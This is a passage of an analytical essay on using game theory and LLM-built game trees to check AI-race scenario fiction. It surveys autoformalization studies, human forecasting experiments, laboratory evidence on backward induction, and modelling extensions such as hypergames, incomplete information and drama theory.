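The first stage deals only with what the players know. The language model receives a description of the game and worked examples, then looks for decision points that a player can't tell apart. It groups these into information sets and writes its reasoning next to the code. In the pause story, for example, it would have to group A's two possible positions after a clean report.

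In the second stage, the model receives the description again, along with the result of the first stage, and writes the whole game tree: who moves when, what they can do, how likely the chance events are, and what each ending is worth. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to three tries to fix the code. The result is a file that Gambit can solve.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 18 games. The largest was a three-card version of poker with 25 decision points. They altered some games and invented others, so that the models couldn't simply remember the answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each translated every description five times, and the researchers compared the trees with the descriptions by hand. These are the numbers of games that GPT-4o got right:

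| Method | Players see every earlier move (7 games) | Something is hidden (11 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the game file directly, right at least once | 4 | 0 |
| pygambit and debugging, without the first stage, right at least once | 7 | 2 |
| Both stages and debugging, right at least once | 7 | 11 |
| Both stages and debugging, right all five times | 7 | 4 |

The typical error was about what each player knows, and the separate first stage fixed much of this problem. With the full system, GPT-4 got 15 of the 18 games right at least once, and GPT-3.5 got one right.

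Getting a game right once in five attempts helps only a user who can recognise the correct version. GPT-4o was correct in all 35 attempts at games without hidden information and in 40 of 55 attempts (73 per cent) at games with it. "Nuclear Crisis", one of the harder games, is also the closest to a story about AI deterrence. Two countries escalate in turn, and then each decides whether to detonate a weapon without knowing what the other has chosen. GPT-4o got this game right in two of five attempts.

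### Code that runs but describes the wrong game

Debugging makes sure the code runs, but code that runs can still describe the wrong game, and a solver will accept it. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) measured separately whether a model's code ran and whether it described the right game. They gave GPT-4o 110 short descriptions (the paper's introduction says 105) of situations that match one of five standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Ten were textbook stories and 100 were new situations from areas such as business, politics and warfare. The model translated each into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, after seeing the prisoner's dilemma as an example.

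The code ran without errors in 98 per cent of cases, but only 88 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. The model made no mistakes on the textbook stories. On the new situations, it was right 90 per cent of the time when the description gave numbers for the payoffs and 83 per cent when it didn't. In most errors, the model assigned payoffs to the wrong outcomes. It also mistranslated some of the new prisoner's dilemmas, even though it had been given a correct example of one.

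The paper contains a mistake of the same kind. Its example of a prisoner's dilemma uses negative numbers for years in prison, but it lists a payoff of 5 for each prisoner when both defect, presumably instead of −5. As printed, joint defection is the best result for both, so there is no dilemma. A solver wouldn't reveal the mistake, because defecting is dominant with either number and the solver would return the expected equilibrium.

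*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates the check on meaning by playing out the translated game and comparing the payoffs with the correct ones. Nearly all the code ran, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got only about 77 per cent of the translations right. The check requires knowing the right payoffs in advance, or at least which standard game the description should produce, and nobody knows either for an AI scenario.

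Deng and colleagues later got all of these descriptions right, along with two others, though 10 of the 112 took a second attempt. But they too stopped at the first correct attempt, which requires someone who can tell whether an attempt is correct.

### What newer models can do

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ability. Newer work on related tasks suggests that models now have little trouble with clear rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games with rules written in formal code. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked out the position after a single move without errors about 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell over longer sequences of moves, and the models sometimes invented rules. *Which LLM is Best for Translating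 Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on turning video game testers' informal goals into planning code. All six were right more than 92 per cent of the time, and ambiguous wording caused some of the remaining failures.

Other systems translate whole rulebooks. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) turned written rules and records of play into working code for ten games, five of them with hidden information. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar with 360 sets of rules from Wikipedia. None of these papers repeats the earlier tests with newer models. None translates a story either, which mostly describes what the characters did instead of listing everything they may do, as a rulebook is supposed to.

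*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) comes closer to what a scenario writer needs, because it starts from a situation and has language models build the game. One model plays each actor and proposes its moves, another assigns payoffs to the endings, and ordinary code works backwards to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a companion paper, *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), each actor's model proposes only one to three actions at a time. The solution is exact only for the options and payoffs the models guessed, so the solver can't find a profitable deviation that no model proposed.

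The person questioning the model can also shape the tree. When Daskalakis and colleagues built a tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, they asked the model for exactly three options for Juliet. They also told it to assume that she would kill herself if grief overwhelmed her, and asked only how likely such grief was. That branch made Shakespeare's ending pass the check.

### Fitting AI risks into standard games

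Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, turned AI risks into games on a much larger scale. To test how language models choose in dangerous situations, they needed many situations with a known structure. They started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of them as involving several actors whose choices affect one another, and identified which of six standard two-by-two games could fit each one. It then wrote a scenario for every match, 1,816 in all. Finally, it scored the scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game, and 1,535 passed.

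In one of these, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. The text describes all four outcomes and identifies the minister's best and worst, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Two people independently sorted 30 of the scenarios into the six games and agreed on 26. A program confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios were in the right order. These results are good reasons to think the scenarios match their games, but they aren't evidence that the games match the risks, because the model chose the game first and then wrote a scenario to fit it.

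In the matching step, the average risk fitted three of the six games. The prisoner's dilemma fitted 501 of the 604 risks and the stag hunt fitted 485, so at least 382 fitted both. The model was instructed to be generous, which explains some of this overlap. But under a treaty to pause AI, each side would cheat on a rival that keeps its word if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and not if it is a stag hunt. If a short description of a risk fits both games, a coder who picks one has added the most important fact about the situation, which is whether each side would cheat.

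The scoring step also changed the mix of games, keeping 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 65 per cent of the stag hunts. Nearly equal numbers of drafts became 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. The difference probably reflects how clearly the model writes each kind of scenario more than how common each kind is in the world. A coder who asks a model for a quick payoff table may face a similar bias.

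The choice of games and format rules out some results from the start. Cobben and colleagues use six of the twelve symmetric games they identify and leave out variants such as Deadlock. The build-or-pause game can become Deadlock when the risk is low, and a method that offers only the six games would misclassify it. They also acknowledge that their format has no room for moves in sequence, repeated play, private information, unequal actors or more than two parties. The pause story needs the first three. For example, the move "A pauses" in a two-by-two table can't include what A would do after its inspectors report.

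Putting a situation into a table also changes how language models respond to it. Across 14 models, adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios made equilibrium choices about 8 percentage points more common and choices that were best for both sides about 11 points less common. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, models chose the equilibrium action in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. If a coder asks a model what a state in the scenario would do, the answer will therefore probably depend on whether the model is given the story or the table.

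### Translating the same story several times

Most of the descriptions in these tests state their payoffs or at least imply their order, but scenario fiction rarely does. The pause story doesn't specify how much either state wants a superintelligence, fears losing control of one, or would suffer from sabotage. A language model will supply these numbers if asked, but it has read the ending and may choose numbers that fit. The published success rates therefore cover only the easier part of the job, and the following protocol keeps the payoffs separate.

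1. Give the story to several translators who work independently, such as three different language models and one person. Each lists the players, their options, what they know, the chance events and the endings, and marks which of these the text states and which are guesses.
2. Compare the trees, beginning with the players, because a missing player affects everything else.
3. Look up every difference in the text. If the text settles it, correct the trees. If it doesn't, keep both versions.
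4. Give the tree to a reader who has not seen the story, and ask for a retelling that covers the branches the plot never reaches. Someone who knows the original then looks for anything that has changed.
5. Add payoffs based on evidence from outside the plot, and run the solver only when everyone accepts the game as a fair version of the story.

Settling the differences by a vote would be a mistake, because the majority can be wrong. For four of the 11 games with hidden information, most of GPT-4o's attempts in the full system were wrong. A translation that differs from the rest may also include something the others left out. Suppose three translations of the pause story let A either stand by or sabotage when it catches B, and a fourth also lets B offer to dismantle its project, which can make cheating profitable. The result of a vote would be that the pause holds, even though the option found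 only in the fourth translation might make it fail.

Agreement is also weak evidence, since models trained on similar text are likely to overlook the same things. This is the main reason to include a person. Deng and colleagues suggest that software could compare features such as the number of players, the outcomes and the information sets. This would save time on long scenarios, but somebody would still have to read the text where the trees differ.

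The retelling should be plain and complete. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) tested a similar translation, from a game script to ordinary language and back. Technical descriptions preserved much more of the script than narrative ones, and short descriptions lost some content. "If the inspectors find nothing, A does not know whether B is building" is therefore better than a tense scene in A's cabinet room.

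The last step also depends on what the coder asks the solver to do. Daskalakis and colleagues had Gambit compute a *limiting logit equilibrium*, which is unique in almost all games. The method starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more responsive to their payoffs. In Myerson's stag hunt it leads to joint racing, the risk-dominant outcome. A coder who saw only this result would think a story in which both sides pause had failed, although joint pausing is also an equilibrium. It is safer to enter the story's strategies and have the software test whether any actor would gain by changing its own.

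## How well games built from descriptions have predicted decisions

When a scenario fails the check, some actor had a better option according to the game's payoffs. There is little direct evidence on whether a real government or company would take that option. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green wrote to 474 addresses for game theorists, asking for evidence that game theory predicts decisions in real conflicts. He received nothing substantive, so he relied on his own tests.

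### Game theorists against role-players

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave three sets of people the same descriptions of six real conflicts, each with a list of possible decisions. The task was to pick the decision the parties had made. Twenty-one game theorists, out of 558 experts he approached, made 99 forecasts. Another 290 people with no special knowledge made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. Another 933 people, mostly students, took roles such as union negotiator or mediator and acted out the conflicts in groups, and Green counted their 158 group decisions as forecasts. The role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

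Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one. These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the resulting eight:

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
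| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
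| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than the students, and the role-players were more accurate than both in every conflict. Pooling forecasts widened the role-players' lead over the game theorists. The most common forecast among the role-playing groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

In the conflict that Green dropped, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, with nobody there to represent the consumers. The game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the role-players. This was the game theorists' best result, and it came in the only case where nobody had to respond to an opponent. Green suggests, following the economist Herbert Gintis, that people act more out of calculated self-interest in anonymous settings than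 when they deal with each other directly.

Of the eight conflicts, the water dispute is the closest to the pause story. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was threatening to bomb it, and both were massing troops on the border. Six of eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. This is only weak evidence that game theorists predict this conflict better than the students, because six or more would be right about 16 per cent of the time even if they were no better.

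### Did the game theorists use game theory?

Of the 90 game theorists who declined Green's request and gave a reason, 72 said they were too busy. Others said that their theory didn't apply or that the descriptions left out too much. One wrote that he would need to know more about the parties' preferences and institutions before he could identify a model. Another said the outcome depended on the players' psychology, which mathematics doesn't study.

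Two published commentaries, one by Erev, Roth and colleagues and one by Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. This prompted Green to run the second study. He looked for types of conflict to which game theorists had applied their methods, such as civil unrest, new competitors entering a market, and disputes over a shared resource, and argued that each of his eight conflicts fitted at least one type. On the three new conflicts, the game theorists averaged 39 per cent accuracy, against 33 for the students and 63 for the role-players.

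*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of another commentary, reports Bolton's objection that designing a role-play already takes some game theory. That may be true, since somebody has to choose the roles and options, but all three groups worked from the same material, so the objection can't explain why one group did so much better. Green (2002) held to his conclusion in *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study.

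In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (unconnected with the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*) thought the design even favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and had a professional reason to do well. But Armstrong was not neutral, since he had supplied part of the data and had told Green beforehand that the journal would accept his paper if he responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers.

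The most serious problem is that the game theorists may not have built any games. They spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each of the first six conflicts and wrote brief notes on their approach. Five economics students rated the notes from 0 to 10 for how far the writer had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts were right 48 per cent of the time when the notes showed more knowledge of game theory and 33 per cent of the time when they showed less, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Green concedes that there is no evidence of formal models, so it is fair to say that he tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. He did find that forecasts were no more accurate when the game theorists had more experience or spent more time on the task.

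Green's experiments are a warning against analyzing AI scenarios too quickly. A coder who reads a story, decides that it is a prisoner's dilemma and announces the result is doing about what Green's experts did. His experiments provide much less evidence about a game tree whose options and payoffs several people have argued over. But most scenarios also leave out the information that the experts missed, about what each party wanted and knew.

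Imagining oneself in the other side's position is not enough either. In *Role Thinking*, Green had 27 naval postgraduates do this for nine conflicts, and their 101 forecasts were barely better than chance. Comparison with past cases worked better. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that experts who made structured use of similar conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, while experts using only their judgement did no better than chance.

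### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining models

The best-known claims of success come from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who began forecasting political decisions with computer models around 1980. His models start from experts' estimates rather than from a story. The experts list everyone who could affect a decision and give each person three numbers: where their preferred outcome falls on a scale, how much influence they have, and how much the issue matters to them compared with everything else.

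Suppose B's government in the pause story is deciding how much access to give inspectors, from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). An expert might supply these numbers, where weight is influence multiplied by concern:

| Actor inside B | Position | Influence | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 70 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Security service | 10 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Data-centre company | 30 | 40 | 80% | 32 |

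A first estimate is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. Here it is 30, because the leaders have the most influence but are preoccupied with other issues. The bargaining game is then used to find which actors would gain by pressing others to move, given who would support whom. Actors who expect to lose a confrontation concede, and the process repeats until further pressure isn't worthwhile.

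In a 1984 article, Bueno de Mesquita used a model to forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The CIA used a commercial version of the model, called Policon, from 1982. In *Factions and Policon*, published in a 1995 collection of declassified articles, CIA analyst Stanley Feder reported that analysts had applied it to more than 80 issues in over 30 countries, and that its forecasts were accurate about 90 per cent of the time.

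In Feder's comparison, Policon and the agency's traditional analyses were both accurate about 90 per cent of the time. Policon's forecasts were more specific, however, and by Feder's account they hit the bull's eye twice as often. That is a real advantage for a policymaker, but a much smaller one than the 90 per cent figure suggests when people quote it without the comparison, as they often do.

Outsiders have had trouble checking Bueno de Mesquita's record. He made many of his forecasts for governments and companies that did not publish them, so outsiders cannot count the misses. He has published some forecasts and described the model in academic work, but the descriptions left out details that a programmer would need. Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to fill these gaps in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), decades after he began using the method.

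It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the game and how much from the experts. If the expert above put the leaders' concern at 90 per cent instead of 50, the first estimate would rise from 30 to 70 before any bargaining. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues compared many models using the same expert interviews about European laws. Simple models that took a weighted average of positions predicted decisions at least as well as elaborate bargaining games. This suggests that good information about what each party wants, and how strongly, may matter more than the equilibrium calculation.

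### Dominant strategies in the laboratory

In an experiment the researcher sets the rules and the money at stake, so a mistake in the game tree can't explain a failed prediction. Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that one well-chosen example is enough to show that not every game quickly produces equilibrium behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma provides many such examples.

Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) found that people cooperated a little under half the time on average across more than a hundred experimental treatments from 1958 to 1992. Some of those games had several rounds. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992) found that students cooperated 37 per cent of the time in games played once with each opponent. The rate was 3 per cent when students were told that the opponent had already defected and 16 per cent when they were told that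 the opponent had cooperated.

Payoffs explain part of this. A person who gives up money to return a stranger's cooperation may care about fairness, and for that person the game is a stag hunt, even if the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. But a concern for fairness can't explain the 37 per cent. Many students defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, yet cooperated when they didn't know. They seem not to have worked through the two cases separately, as they would need to do to find a dominant strategy.

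Many people still cooperate when the stakes are larger. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over £13,000. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found in *Split or Steal?* that 53 per cent chose to split. However, the contestants had talked first and were on television. The temptation to steal was also weaker than in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose opponent stole got nothing either way.

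### Backward induction in the laboratory

The standard test of backward induction is the centipede game. McKelvey and Palfrey used a four-move version in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). The first player can take 40 cents and leave the other player 10, or pass, which doubles both amounts and gives the other player the same choice. If everyone passes, the first player ends up with $6.40 and the second with $1.60. The second player would do better to take $3.20 at the last move, so the first player should take one move earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so the first player should take the 40 cents at the start.

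Only 7 per cent of the games ended that way. The share was 15 per cent with the stakes multiplied by four, and under 1 per cent with six moves instead of four. Players also rarely passed all the way to the end, so most games stopped in the middle.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a small share of altruists, about 5 per cent, who always pass, and they also allowed for mistakes. Selfish players then have a reason to pass for a while too, in the hope that the opponent is an altruist or will mistake them for one. A first player who takes immediately gets 40 cents. One who passes and plans to take at the next chance gets 20 cents if the opponent takes and $1.60 if the opponent passes, so passing pays more on average if the opponent is more than 14 per cent likely to pass. In the four-move game with ordinary stakes, opponents passed about 62 per cent of the time, so passing was the better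 choice.

Later studies support the idea that beliefs and shared gains matter as much as skill. When Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) kept the total prize constant, so that passing created nothing to share, games ended much earlier. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, reported that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players, including every grandmaster, stopped at the first move. Students also stopped sooner when they knew they were facing a chess player. But Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found that world-class chess players almost never stopped at the first move. Lack of ability wasn't the reason they kept passing, because many of them reasoned backwards correctly in a pure counting game where one side wins and the other loses.

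### From students to governments, companies and AI systems

Governments and companies probably play closer to equilibrium than lone students do, because they decide in groups and can pay people to look several moves ahead. Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004) found that groups of three ended centipede games earlier than individuals did. Experience doesn't seem to have the same effect. *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) tested 102 policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience. In a game where refusing an offer leaves both sides with nothing, they rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. Officials who give up money to refuse a low offer may also carry out threats that wouldn't be credible if they cared only about money.

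No experiment has had stakes close to those of superintelligence, and quadrupling a prize gives little evidence of how people would decide at those stakes. Green's role-playing results have a similar limit, since students can draw on ordinary experience to act out a pay dispute, but nobody has experience of commanding a superintelligence project. His results are a reason to run tabletop exercises alongside the formal check, but with less confidence in them than 62 per cent accuracy would suggest.

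We can infer little about how AI systems would play from the human results. Cobben and colleagues found that language models respond differently to a story than to a payoff table, so an analyst would need to test the particular system in situations like those in the scenario.

How well a game predicts decisions also depends on how many steps of reasoning it requires of the players. In the sabotage game, B has to foresee only one decision by A, which a government's staff can surely manage. Working backward from a treaty's known end date to a breach in its first year takes many more steps, and people don't behave that way at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players learn to cooperate until some late round and then defect, and that the first defection comes earlier as they replay the whole game. Two states would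 go through a ten-year treaty only once, so a writer can reasonably have it hold until its last years, unless a single early breach would decide the race.

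## What a payoff matrix leaves out of a story

A game can also fail because the coder left out something that mattered. A payoff table omits most of the story, and some of the missing details can reverse the result. An analyst can put many of them back, but usually has to make more guesses or accept a vaguer answer.

### Options nobody wrote down

In the sabotage game, A can respond to B's cheating only by standing by or by sabotaging B's project, but in practice A could also start building. At a 5 per cent risk of losing control, a joint race gives each state −4.5. A prefers this to the −6 it gets from sabotage, so it would race, and B can foresee that. If A detects the project with probability *d*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) − 4.5*d*, or 5 − 9.5*d*, to B. This is below 0 only when *d* is above about 53 per cent, up from 38 per cent with sabotage. The inspectors in the pause story find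 half of all secret projects, which is enough to deter B if A would respond with sabotage, but not if A would race.

The extra option makes A worse off. A used to get 0, because B complied. Now B cheats, and A gets −14 or −4.5 with equal probability, an average of −9.25. A would do better if it could convincingly rule out racing, since sabotage would then be its best response again.

Where sabotage was too harmful to A (−20) to be a credible threat, the new option helps. A prefers racing to standing by, so B must now expect a race if A catches it, and the pause holds as long as *d* is above 53 per cent.

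Both results assume that A catches up at once. If A's chance of finishing first is *w*, racing is worth 9.5(2*w* − 1) − 4.5 to A and 9.5(1 − 2*w*) − 4.5 to B. When *w* is below about 42 per cent, A prefers sabotage, which is worth −6, and the original 38 per cent is enough. But if sabotage is worth −20 to A and *w* is below about 26 per cent, B gains by cheating even when detection is certain. A writer whose story relies on A racing in response therefore has to say how big a head start B would have.

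Looking for more options can fix this, but it soon becomes a lot of work. Each new option adds outcomes that every player has to rank. Mongin points out that a game with six outcomes allows 720 possible rankings per player, and one with seven allows 5,040, even with no ties. Coders therefore cut players and options, sometimes drastically. Mongin's own game about the Waterloo campaign doesn't include Marshal Grouchy as a player, even though it is meant to explain why Napoleon sent him away with a large part of the army.

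The option of changing the rules is especially easy to miss. Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) quotes the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's objection that analysts treat people in such games as trapped and unable to change their situation. Investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, but nobody does this to people who share a fishery or a forest. Ostrom thinks that whether people can change the rules has to be found out case by case. In the version where B cheats because detection is only 50 per cent, B expects to gain only 0.25 by cheating, so A could probably get B to admit a few more inspectors in return for a small trade concession. A coder who fixes *d* at 50 per cent has assumed that neither state would think of this.

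### When the two sides see different games

So far, both states have usually agreed about the risk of losing control. Suppose instead that A puts it at 5 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent, and that B assumes A shares its view. Without inspections or sabotage, the game at 5 per cent is a prisoner's dilemma, so A builds. B thinks both states are in a stag hunt, so it may well expect A to pause, and in that case it pauses too.

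The outcome where A builds and B pauses is not an equilibrium in either table, because B would rather build at 5 per cent and A would rather pause at 20 per cent. But each state has done the best it can in the game it believes it is playing, so a coder who used one table for both would reject a coherent story.

The operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* in 1977 for situations like this. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player, with the players, options and payoffs as that player sees them. The analyst solves each game to predict what that player will do, then combines the choices to find the outcome. In a more complex version, one player knows that the other is mistaken. If A knew that B feared a 20 per cent risk and assumed A did too, A would have a reason to pretend to share that fear, because if B learned that A was confident, B would build as well and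 A's payoff would fall from 5 to −4.5.

Hypergames can also represent an option that one side has never considered. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used them to study the fall of France in 1940, when the main German attack came through the Ardennes, a route that French planners had largely discounted. In an AI scenario, such an option might be a way to train a superintelligence without a large data centre.

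The economist John Harsanyi had developed a different approach, the *game of incomplete information*, in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which only that player knows, and all players know how likely each type is. Suppose each state, independently of the other, has a 60 per cent chance of being cautious and a 40 per cent chance of being confident. A cautious state puts the risk at 20 per cent, and a confident one puts it at 5 per cent. Confident states always build. A cautious state pauses if its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If cautious states pause, that likelihood is 60 per cent, so there is an equilibrium in which they do. Both states then pause 36 per cent of the time, exactly one builds 48 per cent of the time, and both build 16 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of states were cautious, even two cautious states would build, because each would know its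 rival was at most 40 per cent likely to pause.

Harsanyi's approach is better when a player knows what information it lacks. It can also explain behaviour that looks irrational if the hidden information is ignored. Mongin describes a study by Monika Nalepa of the end of communism in eastern Europe. In some countries, communist leaders gave up power in return for a promise that the new democrats would not ban them from public office. The democrats had an incentive to break the promise, and in a game with full information, the communists would foresee that and refuse to deal. But the secret police had infiltrated the opposition, and only the communists knew how deeply. When the communists offered a deal, the democrats could infer that a ban might hit many of their own people, which gave them a reason to keep the promise.

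Harsanyi's approach requires the coder to supply many beliefs. Myerson (1992) calls it a crucial assumption of game theory that the players all know the model. Harsanyi's players don't know each other's types, but they must know the possible types and their probabilities. Such games can also be too hard to solve. In his model of July 1914, the political scientist Frank Zagare assumes that Britain is firmly committed to defending France, though Germany does not know what Britain will do. Mongin suspects that Zagare made this assumption because nobody can yet solve the full game, and doubts that the assumption describes how others saw Britain at the time.

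Hypergames make it too easy to defend a story, because almost any choice is a best response under some misunderstanding. Circular payoffs have the same problem. A writer who uses a hypergame therefore needs evidence for the misunderstanding from outside the plot, and a reason why it lasts. For example, if A spends two years building huge data centres, B should begin to doubt that A is as frightened as B had thought.

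Analysts can also easily be wrong about what players knew, even with archives. In the 1950s O. G. Haywood, an American air force colonel, analysed the 1944 battle of Avranches as a game in which the American general Bradley and the German general von Kluge chose without seeing each other's plans. According to Mongin, historians later discovered that Bradley had known von Kluge's orders, because the Allies had broken the Enigma code.

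### States and companies as single minds

A payoff table gives each state one ranking of the outcomes. But a group can lack a consistent ranking even if every member has one. Suppose three factions decide B's policy by majority vote, with these preferences:

| Faction in B | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Pause | Build in secret | Build openly |
| Security service | Build in secret | Build openly | Pause |
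| Data-centre company | Build openly | Pause | Build in secret |

The company puts a secret project last because the army would take over its data centres. Two of the three factions prefer pausing to building in secret, two prefer building in secret to building openly, and two prefer building openly to pausing. Whatever B chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If the factions first vote between the two ways of building and then compare the winner with a pause, B pauses. If they first vote between building openly and pausing, B builds in secret. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the policy, and a single payoff for "B" would leave this out.

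A new issue can produce a different majority even if no one's preferences change. Barry Weingast's study in *Analytic Narratives* (1998) divides the United States before the Civil War into the Northeast, the Northwest and the South. As Mongin summarises it, the Northwest was closer to the South on economic policy, so the Union leaned towards farming interests. But the Northwest was closer to the Northeast on slavery, so a different majority could form once slavery became a political issue. In an AI scenario, a government that supports a pause while the debate is about safety might abandon it when the debate turns to jobs or national pride.

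Elections are easier to include, because the coder can treat them as chance events. If each election has a one-in-four chance of bringing in a party that leaves the treaty, the treaty has a 42 per cent chance of surviving three elections. This is a rough approximation, since politicians will act differently if they expect to lose office, but it is better than ignoring elections.

Employees can help enforce a treaty by reporting violations. Suppose B needs 500 people for its secret project and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of telling the inspectors in time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is about 63 per cent. Deterring B takes 53 per cent when A would respond by racing, so the employees could be enough even if the inspectors found nothing themselves. But people who work together on a secret project don't decide independently, and B would choose loyal ones.

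Adding every faction would require the coder to find out what each one wants and whom it can block. A simpler fix is to check a smaller event. Mongin once recommended this method mainly for specific decisions by recognisable people, though he conceded that it could produce analyses that tell historians little they didn't know. "Should the defence minister tell the president about the failed test?" is easier to check than "Does the United States race?", but a scenario's ending usually depends on questions like the second.

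### Wants that change during the story

When critics complain that game theory assumes narrow self-interest, game theorists usually reply that payoffs can include anything a player cares about, such as honour, guilt or revenge. That reply holds as long as the player cares about the same things throughout. In a story that covers ten years, what players care about may change. Leaders may come to trust their rivals, and a treaty that began as a bargain may become part of a country's identity.

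Suppose cheating is worth *T* to B if A doesn't notice, and −8 if A catches and sabotages it. B then complies if the chance of detection is above *T*/(*T* + 8). At the start *T* is 5, so the threshold is 38 per cent. If years of compliance make cheating feel shameful and *T* falls to 2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. If *T* falls below 0, B complies even without inspectors. *T* could also rise if a new generation of leaders came to see the treaty as a humiliation.

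In the 1990s Nigel Howard, a mathematician who had worked on arms control, developed *drama theory* to describe how conflicts change the people in them. Each character takes a position, which is the outcome it wants the others to accept, and says what it will do if they refuse. The analyst looks for dilemmas, where a character's preferences undermine what it has said, such as a threat it would rather not carry out or a promise it is tempted to break. Howard argued that dilemmas produce emotions, such as anger or goodwill, and that these push characters to change their preferences, find new options or give up their positions. The changes can create new dilemmas, and the drama continues until none are left.

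A's empty threat in the version with costly sabotage is a dilemma of this kind. In drama theory, A has several ways out, and each would continue the story differently. A could become so angry at B's betrayal that standing by feels worse than sabotage, think of a response it likes better (such as racing), or drop the threat and offer B something.

Drama theory helps find these turning points, but it doesn't determine how a character will respond to them, so it allows nearly any continuation. A writer can check each chapter using the payoffs the characters have in that chapter. The cause of a change in payoffs should also appear before the plot needs the change. If a character could see the change coming, the writer should check whether it would have acted earlier. For example, if A can see that B's next leaders will hate the treaty, A may want stricter inspections while the current leaders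 are still in power.

### Many options and no numbers

In real disputes, each side often has a dozen possible actions, and nobody can say how much more a side prefers one situation to another. The *Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, which the systems engineers Keith Hipel and Liping Fang and the mathematician Marc Kilgour developed from the late 1980s, needs only each side's ranking of the situations. Each option is something a side either does or doesn't do, and a situation is one combination of these choices. The analyst deletes the impossible combinations, then records each side's ranking and the moves it can make from each situation. In a study of a polluted water supply in Elmira, Ontario, five options gave 32 combinations, of which only nine were possible.

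The model has several tests for whether a player would leave a situation, depending on what the player expects to happen next:

- Under *Nash stability*, the player has no move to a situation it prefers. It ignores any response.
- Under *general metarationality*, the opponent can answer every tempting move in a way that leaves the player no better off than before. The answer may hurt the opponent too.
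- *Symmetric metarationality* adds that the player has no further move that would escape the punishment.
- Under *sequential stability*, only answers that the opponent itself would prefer count as punishment.

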